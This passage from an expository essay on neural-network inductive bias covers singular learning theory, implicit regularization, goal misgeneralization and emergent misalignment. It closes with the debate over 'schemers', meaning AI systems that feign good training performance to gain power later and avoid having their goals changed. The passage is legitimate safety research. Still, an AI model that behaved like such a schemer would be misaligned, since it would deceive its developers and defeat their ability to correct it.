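Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, measures simplicity by how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as one demands a closer fit. This measure makes no reference to programs. In the definition given in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), v(ε) is the share of the prior volume where the expected loss is within ε of its minimum. For small ε, v(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a smaller λ means that nearly optimal settings are more plentiful.

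With two weights a and b and an excess loss of a²+b², the good settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. With d weights and a single bowl-shaped minimum, λ is d/2. If the excess loss is a²b² instead, it is zero along both axes, and the good settings form a cross whose area shrinks roughly like the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the part of the cross within a square of side 2 has an area of about 0.22. Neural networks have many such degenerate minima because of redundancies like the unused hidden unit described above.

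Watanabe's main theorem concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts from a prior over weights and reweights them by how well they predict the data. For n examples, the free energy of the region around a solution is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

where L is the solution's average loss per example. The learner's final distribution, the posterior, concentrates where the free energy is lowest. The first term is the cost of imperfect fit. The second arises because n examples can only tell apart losses that differ by about 1/n. Settings within that distance of the optimum fill a volume of about n^(-λ), and the negative logarithm of this volume is λ ln n.

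A simpler but less accurate solution can therefore win. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) derives that this happens when n/ln n is less than the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. A later section discusses the paper's application of this condition to human values. The table compares the two penalties when the simpler solution's loss is 0.001 higher and its λ is 50 lower.

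| Training examples | Cost of the simpler solution's extra loss | Cost of the accurate solution's extra complexity | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 | Simpler |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | Simpler |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | More accurate |

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes the same trade-off in terms of compression, where a simpler solution with a higher loss can give a shorter code when there is little data.

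If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the preference for the simpler one grows with the amount of data and never reverses, because their free energies differ by the gap in λ times ln n. With a gap of 1 and a million examples, the odds are about a million to one in favor of the simpler one. More data of the same kind can therefore strengthen a preference between two functions even though it contains no evidence about which is right.

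The theorem holds for Bayesian learning with large amounts of data, and Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts what gradient descent finds. There is some evidence that it can. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ and later moved to a memorizing solution with a higher estimated λ, much as a posterior would as n grows.

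### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* compares the learning coefficient, λ, to the length of a program. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) objects that a function with a low λ need not be simple, and gives a family of polynomials as a counterexample. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, was unsure about that example but agreed that such cases exist.

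A simpler function can have a higher learning coefficient, λ, as in the one-weight model f(x) = (1-w²)x². At w = 0 the function is x², and a small change in w changes the squared error in proportion to w⁴, so λ is 1/4. At w = 1 the function is 0 everywhere, which is simpler by any ordinary standard, but the squared error grows with the square of the change in w, so λ is 1/2.

Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting within a given model, which differs from program length. He also granted that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks generalize well on natural data, and only reduces that question to why their loss and learning coefficients are low there. Skalse thinks a low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks, but he attributes this to the parameter-function map. His critique seems right on this point, because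 the free energy formula holds for both good and bad architectures. Something else has to explain why the functions that networks represent with a low λ are also useful.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves a theorem that connects the two notions in one direction. Solomonoff induction assigns data a code length, which is short if short programs can generate the data. For a broad class of computable models, this code length is at most nL + λ ln n, up to lower-order terms. The proof constructs a single program that draws weights from the model's prior in ever finer detail and generates data from them. Solomonoff induction averages over all programs, including this one. A low loss and a low λ therefore guarantee a short description of the data, apart from the length needed to describe the model. The converse does not follow, since data with a short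 program can still have a high λ in an unsuitable architecture.

### An error bound without a fixed distribution

Almost all the guarantees so far concern new examples from the training distribution, but Bushnaq derives one that holds for inputs from any source, even if the source changes partway through. It applies to a Bayesian learner that predicts labels one at a time and updates after each. Over N examples, the learner's total error in bits exceeds that of any reference weight setting by at most C + Nε. Here C is the number of bits needed to single out the reference setting's behaviour under the prior, defined as log2(1/V), where V is the share of prior volume taken up by weight settings whose outputs match the reference setting's on every possible input, to within a tolerance ε.

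Suppose, for example, that two functions agree on all the training inputs, and the wrong one has 1,023 times the prior volume of the right one. At the first input where they disagree, the learner gives the right answer a probability of only 1/1,024, an error of ten bits. The correct label then rules out the wrong function, so the total error stays within the bound. If nobody supplies labels after training, however, the learner can make the same mistake indefinitely. The theorem limits the total error made while learning from a change of distribution, but it doesn't guarantee good behavior before any correction.

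### Minimum-norm regression by hand

Implicit regularization is easy to follow in a linear model with two weights and a single training example, the input (1, 2) with label 5. Every setting on the line w1 + 2w2 = 5 fits it perfectly. For the squared error, halved for convenience, the gradient is

(w1 + 2w2 - 5) · (1, 2)

Each step of gradient descent is therefore a multiple of (1, 2), and the weights can only move along that direction.

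- From (0, 0), the weights reach the line at (1, 2), the point on it nearest the origin. This is the minimum-norm solution.
- From (2, -1), they reach the line at (3, 1).

The starting point (2, -1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), so training keeps all of it and adds (1, 2). With more weights and examples, gradient descent likewise ends at the minimum-norm solution plus the part of the starting point that is perpendicular to all the training inputs.

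Both solutions output 5 on the training input, and they agree on every multiple of it. On the input (2, -1), however, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 5. That second output comes entirely from the initialization, because the training data do not constrain the weights in this direction. Further training on the same example would never change it. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, would remove the part of the weights left over from initialization.

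The optimizer also matters. Suppose a different optimizer uses only the sign of each gradient component and moves both weights by equal small amounts. From (0, 0), it reaches the line at about (1.67, 1.67). The data, model and starting point are the same, and the training error is again zero, but the learned function is different.

### Maximum margins and low rank

In classification, training usually minimizes the logistic loss, which shrinks as the output for the correct class grows but never reaches zero. If a linear rule can separate the classes, its weights therefore keep growing forever, and only their direction affects the final decision. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for small enough steps, this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the rule whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens because an example's influence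 on the gradient shrinks exponentially as the output for its correct class grows, so the examples nearest the boundary eventually determine the direction.

In this setting, the influence of the starting point eventually disappears, although this can take a very long time. If the training example (1, 2) now belongs to the positive class and training starts again from (2, -1), the direction of the weights converges to that of (1, 2), where the second weight is twice the first. But after a million steps with a step size of 1, the weights are still nearly equal, at about (5.1, 5.2). Lyu and Li proved a weaker result in 2020 for many deep networks without bias terms. Once training has separated the classes, the weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but may not have the largest margin possible.

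Matrix factorization shows how depth changes the bias of gradient descent. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix, one whose rows are all linear combinations of a few rows, from a few measurements. Suppose three entries of a two-by-two matrix are observed to be 1 and the fourth is unobserved. If gradient descent adjusts the four entries directly, starting from zero, the fourth stays at 0 because the training loss doesn't depend on it. If gradient descent instead adjusts two matrices whose product is the estimate, starting from very small random values, the fourth entry ends near 1, the only value that gives the matrix rank 1.

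The difference arises because the gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so each component of the product grows in proportion to its current size. In this example, the observations at first make two components grow at relative rates of about 1.6 and 0.6. The faster one fits the data while the slower one is still close to zero, and smaller starting values make the separation sharper.

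*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) cites many proofs that gradient descent recovers low-rank matrices for various widths and depths. Much of this work assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. The small example doesn't meet this condition because one of its entries is unmeasured. There is no comparably complete result on which function gradient descent will select for networks with nonlinear units and natural data.

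### Flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if moving the weights some distance in any direction barely raises the loss, and sharp if small movements raise it a lot. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima generalize better. One reason is that weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, and so with fewer bits. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider this tendency fairly robust despite known counterexamples, and note that it has inspired optimizers that search for flat minima.

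The main objection, from Dinh and colleagues in 2017, is that sharpness can change while the function stays the same. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not affect the network's output. For example, suppose a linear model has output abx and loss (ab-1)². The greatest curvature of the loss is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 20,000 at a = 100 and b = 0.01. Both settings compute the same function, so they generalize equally well.

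One reply is to use a measure that doesn't change under smooth changes of coordinates. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the local learning coefficient, λ computed near one solution, as such a measure. In the example it is 1/2 at both points. Another reply is to count volume under a fixed prior. If the weights have a standard normal distribution, the probability density at (100, 0.01) is about e^4999 times lower than at (1, 1), so the sharpness there hardly affects how often random weights produce the function. P(f) adds up the probability of all settings that compute f, so rescaling one of them doesn't change the total.

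Another reply is that training would not normally reach the rescaled point. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps a²-b² constant in this example, so it can end near (100, 0.01) only if it starts with a similarly lopsided pair of weights. Flatness can still be informative about test error among the solutions that training does reach. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues that used extra, misleading data to produce networks with test errors ranging from a few percent to nearly 100%. A robust measure of flatness closely followed the test error.

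These replies support flatness as a correlate of good generalization, provided it is measured carefully, but they do not make it a fundamental explanation. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that one still has to explain why solutions differ so much in flatness. Their own explanation is that simple functions occupy more volume in parameter space.

### Volume or path

The simplicity-bias and implicit-regularization accounts differ over what the optimizer contributes. In the simplicity-bias account, which function the network learns depends on how much of parameter space, weighted by a prior, produces that function. The optimizer then only has to sample low-loss parameter settings in proportion to their prior probability. The starting point and the choice of optimizer also matter under implicit regularization, because the result depends on the path training takes through parameter space.

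Gradient descent and Bayesian conditioning can give exactly the same distribution over solutions. In the regression example, if both starting weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, gradient descent fixes the component along (1, 2) and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. Conditioning the same normal prior on w1 + 2w2 = 5 also fixes the first component and leaves the distribution of the second unchanged, so the solutions from many training runs follow the Bayesian posterior. If training instead starts very close to zero, the perpendicular component stays close to zero, and the solutions no longer resemble draws from that posterior.

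Differences between runs are not in themselves evidence for the implicit-regularization account, since random draws from a posterior also differ. Changing the scale of the initial weights is an ambiguous test if the initialization is treated as the prior, because it changes the prior too. Clearer evidence would be a systematic change in the learned functions when only the optimizer or the order of the examples changes, while the prior and the final training loss stay the same.

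Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest volume hypothesis, which says that training samples exactly from the posterior, is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent with suitable added noise would do this only after an unrealistically long time. They favour a weaker version, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior volume of its surroundings, but the optimizer may be biased toward some points within the region.

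Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check and gradient descent can also generalize differently. For matrix factorization with certain activation functions, or with none, Guess and Check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than weights drawn without looking at the data. Gradient descent provably generalizes well in some of the same cases. Without activation functions, Guess and Check fails because each entry of a very wide random product is a sum of many small terms, so the entries become nearly independent and the observed ones carry almost no information about the others. They also prove that, with no activation function and suitably normalized weights, Guess and Check improves with depth until it generalizes perfectly. This is because a single direction tends to dominate in a product of many random matrices, so most of the prior volume lies near low-rank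 matrices.

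## What each account predicts about goals off-distribution

### Goal-environment ambiguity

Suppose a company trains a system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer. Even if every label is right, the system could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, but the answers differ once the code contains faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

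*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains goal-environment ambiguity in terms of policies, which are rules that give a system's action in each situation. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if they have exactly the same optimal policies under every training distribution. The paper considers a training method that may output any system that acts optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it outside training, the method may output a system that pursues the wrong goal outside training, because a system that pursues the wrong goal everywhere also acts optimally in training.

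Labelling errors can make the training data favour the wrong goal, rather than merely fail to distinguish between the goals. The paper proves that if the engineer makes errors that a system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal for the training reward predicts the engineer.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker, one-sided condition. A level (one layout of an environment) fails to distinguish a proxy goal from the intended goal if every optimal policy for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. For example, if a piece of cheese lies on every shortest route to the corner of a maze, an agent that takes a shortest route to the corner also collects the cheese as fast as possible. An agent that seeks only the cheese may stop before the corner, so the goals differ, but training in this maze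 never penalizes an agent for seeking the corner.

These results show what can happen when training does not favour any one optimal system over the others. Real training has an inductive bias, and each of the four accounts suggests which goal that bias favours. But the theorems behind these accounts are not about goals, so each prediction requires at least one step of inference beyond them.

### Near and far from the training data

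On the manifold account, training constrains a network near the surface where the data lie and leaves it largely unconstrained elsewhere. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and data in a flat subspace. As in the regression example, gradient descent moves the first-layer weights only within the subspace, so their perpendicular components keep their random starting values. These leftover components make the output sensitive to changes that take the input off the subspace. If ℓ of the d input dimensions lie off the subspace and k of the m hidden units are active, the gradient in those directions very probably has a size of at least

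√(kℓ / (2md))

For photographs that each consist of 3,072 numbers and lie in a ten-dimensional subspace, with half the units active, this is about 0.5. If the output were 5 and the gradient stayed constant, a change of length 10 in the right direction would bring the output to zero. By comparison, an input whose numbers are all around 1 has a length of about 55. Melamed and colleagues also prove that small changes of this kind can flip the classification, provided the off-subspace dimensions far outnumber the hidden units. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the sensitivity.

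Extending this account to goals is an inference. An agent's choice between two objects is also an output of its network, so off the surface it should depend partly on leftover random weights. Failures should then become more common farther from the surface and differ between training runs, and the agent need not be pursuing any goal when it fails. This fits the agent in Shah and colleagues' experiments that got stuck when its view was upside down much better than the one that skilfully followed the wrong bot.

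But behaviour far from the data isn't necessarily erratic. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes how a ReLU network, which is piecewise linear, extends its outermost piece indefinitely. If a network has learned x² between -3 and 3 and its last piece has a slope of 6, it outputs 51 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that predictions often drift toward a constant instead, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. An agent might then repeat whichever action training rewarded most often. In a game whose levels always end on the right, constantly moving right could look like pursuing a goal until an obstacle required a different response.

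The prediction also depends on how one measures distance. Moving the reward to another part of a maze changes very few pixels, so a situation that separates two goals can be close to the training data when distance is measured in pixels. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead measured distance in the internal activations of language models. It studied emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) on narrowly bad examples. The models misbehaved less on prompts farther from the fine-tuning data, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. This supports the idea that training acts locally. Behaviour improved with distance because the models had just learned to misbehave, and the effect of that training faded.

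### Goals made of reusable parts

If a network builds its behaviour from reusable parts, one part may represent the target and another, a route-finder, may work out how to reach it. An agent with 20 goals could then use one route-finder and a way to select the target, rather than 20 separate route-finders. A change in the selected target would redirect the agent but leave its skill intact, as happens in goal misgeneralization. Damage to the shared route-finder would make the agent incompetent at every goal.

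This too is an inference, since the compositional theorems concern how many units and examples a function needs, not whether any unit represents a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct support by showing that changing a single activation could steer which goal a network pursued. But the paper describes the network's goals as redundant and distributed, so a single clean selector is an idealization.

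Shared parts should also cause training on one kind of request to change behavior on others. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers is s + c for requests about code and s for all other requests, where s is a shared weight and c is a weight specific to code. Both start at zero, and fine-tuning on code examples alone raises the tendency for code to 1. Both weights affect the output equally on these examples, so gradient descent changes them equally and ends at s = c = 0.5. The tendency for all other requests therefore rises to 0.5.

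The narrow solution, s = 0 and c = 1, fits the fine-tuning data just as well, but its squared weights add up to 1 instead of 0.5. Adding harmless examples from other subjects would rule out the broad solution. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports a similar asymmetry in real language models. The models could learn the narrow task alone, but the general solution was more stable and more efficient.

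Li and colleagues doubt that one shared part explains such spreading. They found that the directions in the models' activations that went with misbehaviour were similar across fine-tuning datasets with the same format, but not across datasets with different formats. A defender of the compositionality account can reply that there are several shared parts, but this makes the account hard to refute unless researchers identify the parts before fine-tuning and predict where what the model learns will spread.

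### The shortest goal that fits

On the simplicity-bias account, random weights that fit the training data mostly compute functions with short descriptions. If this carries over to goals, a trained system should pursue whichever goal has the shortest description among those that fit the training data. It should pursue that goal coherently across situations, because a policy that switches between goals usually takes longer to describe. Training with any reasonable optimizer should also lead to the same goal.

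Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, provide the main published support for the claim about optimizers. For each of several small classification problems, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies roughly matched the Bayesian posterior, both for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and for variants such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Optimizer, batch size and learning rate had smaller effects.

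Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its labels on a test set of the same kind as the training data, so they count two functions as the same if they differ only off-distribution. Their experiments are good evidence about in-distribution generalization, but they do not show that training chooses between goals according to the posterior.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) extends the argument to goals. If path dependence is low, every training run ends at roughly the simplest solution that fits, whatever happened early on. If path dependence is high, runs diverge, and the proxies a system picks up early affect where it ends. Hubinger cites work by Mingard and colleagues as evidence for low path dependence, along with networks that settle on an exact algorithm for arithmetic after a long period of poor performance. The evidence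 cited for high path dependence is that copies of one language model generalized differently after fine-tuning on the same data. Hubinger then leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both possible.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the free energy formula to human values. Values with many exceptions and edge cases may be much more complex than a rule that handles most training examples, so training on limited data can favour the simpler rule.

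Testing the prediction requires knowing in advance which goal is simpler for the network. In evhub's example, a network trained on shapes that differ in both colour and outline relies on colour, which evhub attributes partly to colour being easier to implement. In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Simplicity can explain either result afterwards, so neither tests the prediction well without an independent measure of the network's prior.

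Coherence is easier to measure. *Understanding Goal Generalisation* assigns each object a score, and the difference between two objects' scores gives the probability that the agent chooses one over the other. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In this study, scores fitted to some pairs of objects predicted the more frequent choice for 89.7% of the held-out pairs. This test shows whether an agent has a consistent ranking, but not whether that ranking is the simplest one that fits its training.

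### A maze with the reward in one corner

Imagine an agent that learns to find a battery in a series of mazes where the battery is always in the top right corner. The goals "go to the battery" and "go to the top right corner" earn the same reward in these mazes. Suppose the corner goal is 5 bits shorter in the description language that corresponds to the network's prior.

A small gap like this is plausible if the agent already represents both the battery and the corner, because describing its goal then only requires naming one of them. In a reply to evhub, Robert Kirk makes a similar point about more capable systems, whose goals could point to concepts in their model of the world. In an efficient code, a concept that comes up 32 times as often as another has a name that is 5 bits shorter.

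Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so the prior odds are 2^5, or 32 to 1, in favour of the corner goal. A thousand more mazes of the same kind leave the odds unchanged, because the same routes are rewarded under both goals. If the battery is somewhere else, and the rewarded behaviour has a probability of 0.95 under the battery goal and 0.05 under the corner goal, the maze provides evidence of 19 to 1, or about 4.25 bits, for the battery goal.

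| Mazes that separate the goals | Odds | Probability of the battery goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 to 1 for the corner | 3% |
| 1 | 1.7 to 1 for the corner | 37% |
| 2 | 11 to 1 for the battery | 92% |
| 3 | 214 to 1 for the battery | 99.5% |

Two such mazes are therefore enough to reverse the preference, and 24 mazes would be enough even if the corner goal were 100 bits shorter. Simplicity determines which goal a Bayesian learner prefers only when the data contain almost no evidence that distinguishes the goals.

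The calculation compares only two goals, but others also fit. One is "Go to the corner, except in these two mazes". Picking out a single maze from a thousand takes about 10 bits, so specifying two exceptions takes more than the 5 bits it saves. A hybrid with a shorter description, such as going to the battery when it is close and to the corner otherwise, might remain plausible. The starting odds are also uncertain, because a 5-bit gap is small enough that a change of description language could reverse it. A different architecture might therefore favour the battery from the start.

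### Why gradient descent need not follow the odds

For a Bayesian learner, the number of mazes that separate the goals matters, and two are enough whether the training set contains ten mazes or a million. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes average reward, so the share of such mazes matters too. If reward ranges from 0 to 1 and two mazes in a million separate the goals, an agent that always seeks the corner loses at most 0.000002 in average reward.

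Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels separates the goals, and training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum. If α is at most ε, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal optimally after training and performs badly on the intended goal. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find that policy. In one of their maze environments, though, standard training produced goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the levels separated the goals.

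They also prove that a different training objective avoids the problem. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the maximum reward, and training minimizes this worst shortfall. Any policy within ε of the best for this objective stays within ε of the maximum reward on every mix of levels the adversary can choose. If an agent ignored the battery, the adversary would give it many mazes with the battery outside the corner. The guarantee requires an adversary that can find or construct such mazes and a reward that is correct in them.

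Gradient descent can also update much less than a Bayesian learner on the same evidence. Consider an agent with one adjustable number, the log-odds of heading for the battery in a maze that separates the goals. If it heads there with probability p and receives a reward of 1 when it does, the expected gradient is p(1-p). With p = 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.1, one such maze raises the log-odds by an average of about 0.007 bits, whereas the Bayesian learner's odds between the two goals moved by 4.25 bits. If p is almost zero, learning almost stops, because the agent hardly ever reaches the battery and gets the reward.

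The result of training also depends on repetition and order. A Bayesian learner counts each maze once, whereas a training program can present the same two mazes thousands of times, until the agent learns the battery goal or memorizes both routes. The order of the evidence doesn't affect Bayesian odds, but gradient descent usually takes smaller steps late in training, so two informative mazes near the end may hardly change the weights.

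### Goals left over from earlier training

On the implicit-regularization account, the learned goal depends on where training starts and how it proceeds. *Understanding Goal Generalisation* models this for agents that train on one goal object and then on another. In the model, each feature, such as a colour or a shape, has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal object changes its features' values until they sum to a fixed target.

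Suppose the target is 2, all values start at zero, and all features learn equally fast. Training on red crosses gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. If the agent then trains on red rings, they are already worth 1 because they are red, so "red" and "ring" each gain half of the remaining 1.

| Training order | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of a red cross | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
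| Crosses, then rings | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Rings, then crosses | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

In each case, the agent ends up preferring the object from its first stage, even though the second stage rewarded only the other one. Because "red" already has value, the agent learns less value for the new shape. Each stage moves the values the shortest distance that gives the goal object its target value, just as gradient descent in the regression example moves the weights to the nearest point that fits. In the full model, the agent learns the values of some features faster than others, and these salient features take a larger share of the value.

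A Bayesian learner would show no such order effect. The effect may be small in practice, since a fitted version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

Initialization can have a large effect even on ordinary test accuracy. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and varied the size of its random starting weights by a factor of 25. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, the network reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every size, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the gap. Adam reduced it to 4.3 points, and well-tuned SGD with weight decay and a higher learning rate removed it.

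The contrast between optimizers is more informative than the gap itself, because larger starting weights also change the prior. With the same data and learning rate, SGD and Adam both reached high training accuracy, but the starting weights affected the result much more under SGD. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the choice of optimizer is an inductive bias and can lead to qualitatively different solutions.

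Extending these findings to goals requires assuming that an early preference persists as the influence of the starting weights does. This is plausible for preferences that later training data never test, since nothing in those data corrects them. But Das and colleagues' results also suggest that a well-regularized training recipe might erase much of what came before.

### The predictions side by side

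The simplicity-bias account differs from the implicit-regularization account most clearly in its predictions about training order and optimizers, and from the manifold account in its predictions about distance from the training data. Variation across random seeds counts against the simplicity-bias account only if it exceeds what the posterior implies. If the odds are 32 to 1 against the battery goal, about 3% of runs should learn it. After one maze that separates the goals, about 37% should.

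In the table, italics mark predictions that extend a published theorem, model or experiment about networks. The others are inferences from the account alone.

| Observable | Manifold | Compositionality | Simplicity bias | Implicit regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | *Often low far from the data* | *High if the parts that produce skill still work* | High | Either, since an old goal may persist whole or mix with a new one |
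| Effect of distance | *Failures grow with distance* | Small if the situation combines familiar parts | Small while the short rule still applies | No clear prediction |
| Variation across seeds | *High far from the data* | No clear prediction | *Only as much as the posterior implies* | *High unless training erases the starting point* |
| Order effects | No clear prediction | Earlier training supplies the parts that later training reuses | None if the full data are the same | *Early goals persist and limit new ones* |
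| Swapping optimizers | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | *Small* | *Can change the learned goal* |
| Spread through shared concepts | *Mainly to inputs close to the new data* | *To any behaviour that uses the changed part* | Broad if the broad rule is shorter | Broad if the broad change needs less movement of the weights |

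## The dispute over whether training favours the intended goal

The four accounts leave open whether inductive bias favours the goal that developers intend. Much of the disagreement about this among AI safety researchers concerns schemers, which Carlsmith (2023) defines in *Scheming AIs* as systems that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. For example, a schemer might write good code throughout training because it expects its developers to change its goals otherwise. To do this, it needs situational awareness, meaning that it understands how its developers are training it.

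Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware system slightly above human level, if developers train it on varied, long tasks with the standard methods of 2023. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The two estimates cover slightly different cases, but the gap largely reflects a disagreement about what follows from the number of goals that would lead to scheming.

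### The counting argument

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the period over which training rewards it. Carlsmith's counting argument compares the systems that could earn high reward:

1. A system that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal. It must want the coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, provided that performing well in training is a good way to gain power.
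3. Far more possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step, which assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of these systems. Training may favour one kind over the others, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may choose a Mexican restaurant in a town with ten times as many Chinese ones.

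Even an enormous ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals might not matter. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. One hundred extra steps would then cancel the ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million. But a step shifts the odds only if schemers do slightly worse at something that affects training. If a schemer earns full reward, gradient descent has no shortfall to correct, much as mazes with the battery in the corner cannot distinguish the battery goal from the corner goal. The pressure against schemers would have to come from elsewhere. For instance, before a system understands its training, a schemer-like goal will sometimes reduce its reward. Afterwards, the schemer has to use some of its computation to decide whether to keep cooperating.

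Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, the "hazy counting argument". Many goals would lead to scheming, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. He would not reason this way about a system that performs well so that its developers get pay rises, because only one peculiar goal leads to that behaviour.

Under both the simplicity-bias and implicit-regularization accounts, training does not draw uniformly over goals, so the strict argument fails if either account is true. The hazy version assumes none of the four accounts. It is based on ignorance about inductive bias, so it becomes weaker as soon as any of the accounts yields a definite prediction about schemers.

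### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network must compute a fairly specific function to generalize, but it can fit its training examples and still do almost anything on new ones. Functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones therefore vastly outnumber functions that generalize. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that fails on new data.

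Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all the training problems correctly. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other problem wrong, but real networks still learn to add.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on held-out data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. On a test where guessing scores 50%, these networks scored below 53%. Their weights were usually close to those of ordinarily trained networks, which scored 98.5%.

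According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. The probabilities then depend on how one divides the outcomes. If the only outcomes are "scheming" and "no scheming", each gets 50%.

They think the parody defeats the hazy version as well, since there also seem to be lots of ways to overfit. Carlsmith replies that giving overfitting substantial weight would have been reasonable before there was any evidence, but that the evidence then counted against it. This evidence bears on scheming only if generalizing functions have some property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but it might favour schemers.

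The parody shows that we can't infer how probable a kind of function or goal is directly from how many there are. It does not show that schemers are improbable, because the evidence against overfitting comes from tests that a schemer would pass. An overfitted network gets new sums wrong, but a schemer does well on new examples from the training distribution and on any other test that it recognizes as one. Belrose and Pope also cite results by Miller and colleagues in which training performance predicted test performance even when the test set looked fairly different from the training set. Those results concern accuracy, and a schemer could be just as accurate as the system its developers wanted.

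Belrose and Pope also reject a possible defence of the counting argument, that goals, unlike functions, are the right things to count because they cause behaviour. They regard a goal as a summary of behaviour that a network produces through many context-dependent habits, and argue that a separate, interchangeable goal component would be inefficient to learn. Carlsmith objects that people have explicit goals that explain their actions, as when someone buys a flight because they want to go to New York. If Belrose and Pope are right, there is little reason to count goals, but scheming remains possible, since habits can also together produce a pattern of seeking power.

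### Counting programs instead of functions

In a reply to Belrose and Pope, Hubinger argues that the parody counts the wrong things. If a program is chosen by tossing a coin for every bit of an endless string, a program whose essential instructions take n bits has probability 2^(-n) of being chosen, whatever the remaining bits are. A program that memorizes the 992 sums and takes its other answers from the random bits must first spell out the memorized answers, which takes about 14,000 bits. All such programs together are therefore far less probable than a rule for addition that takes a few hundred bits, so overfitting is unlikely from the start when programs are counted this way.

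Scheming need not be. Hubinger compares systems that have the same knowledge and planning ability and differ only in their goals. With made-up numbers, suppose that:

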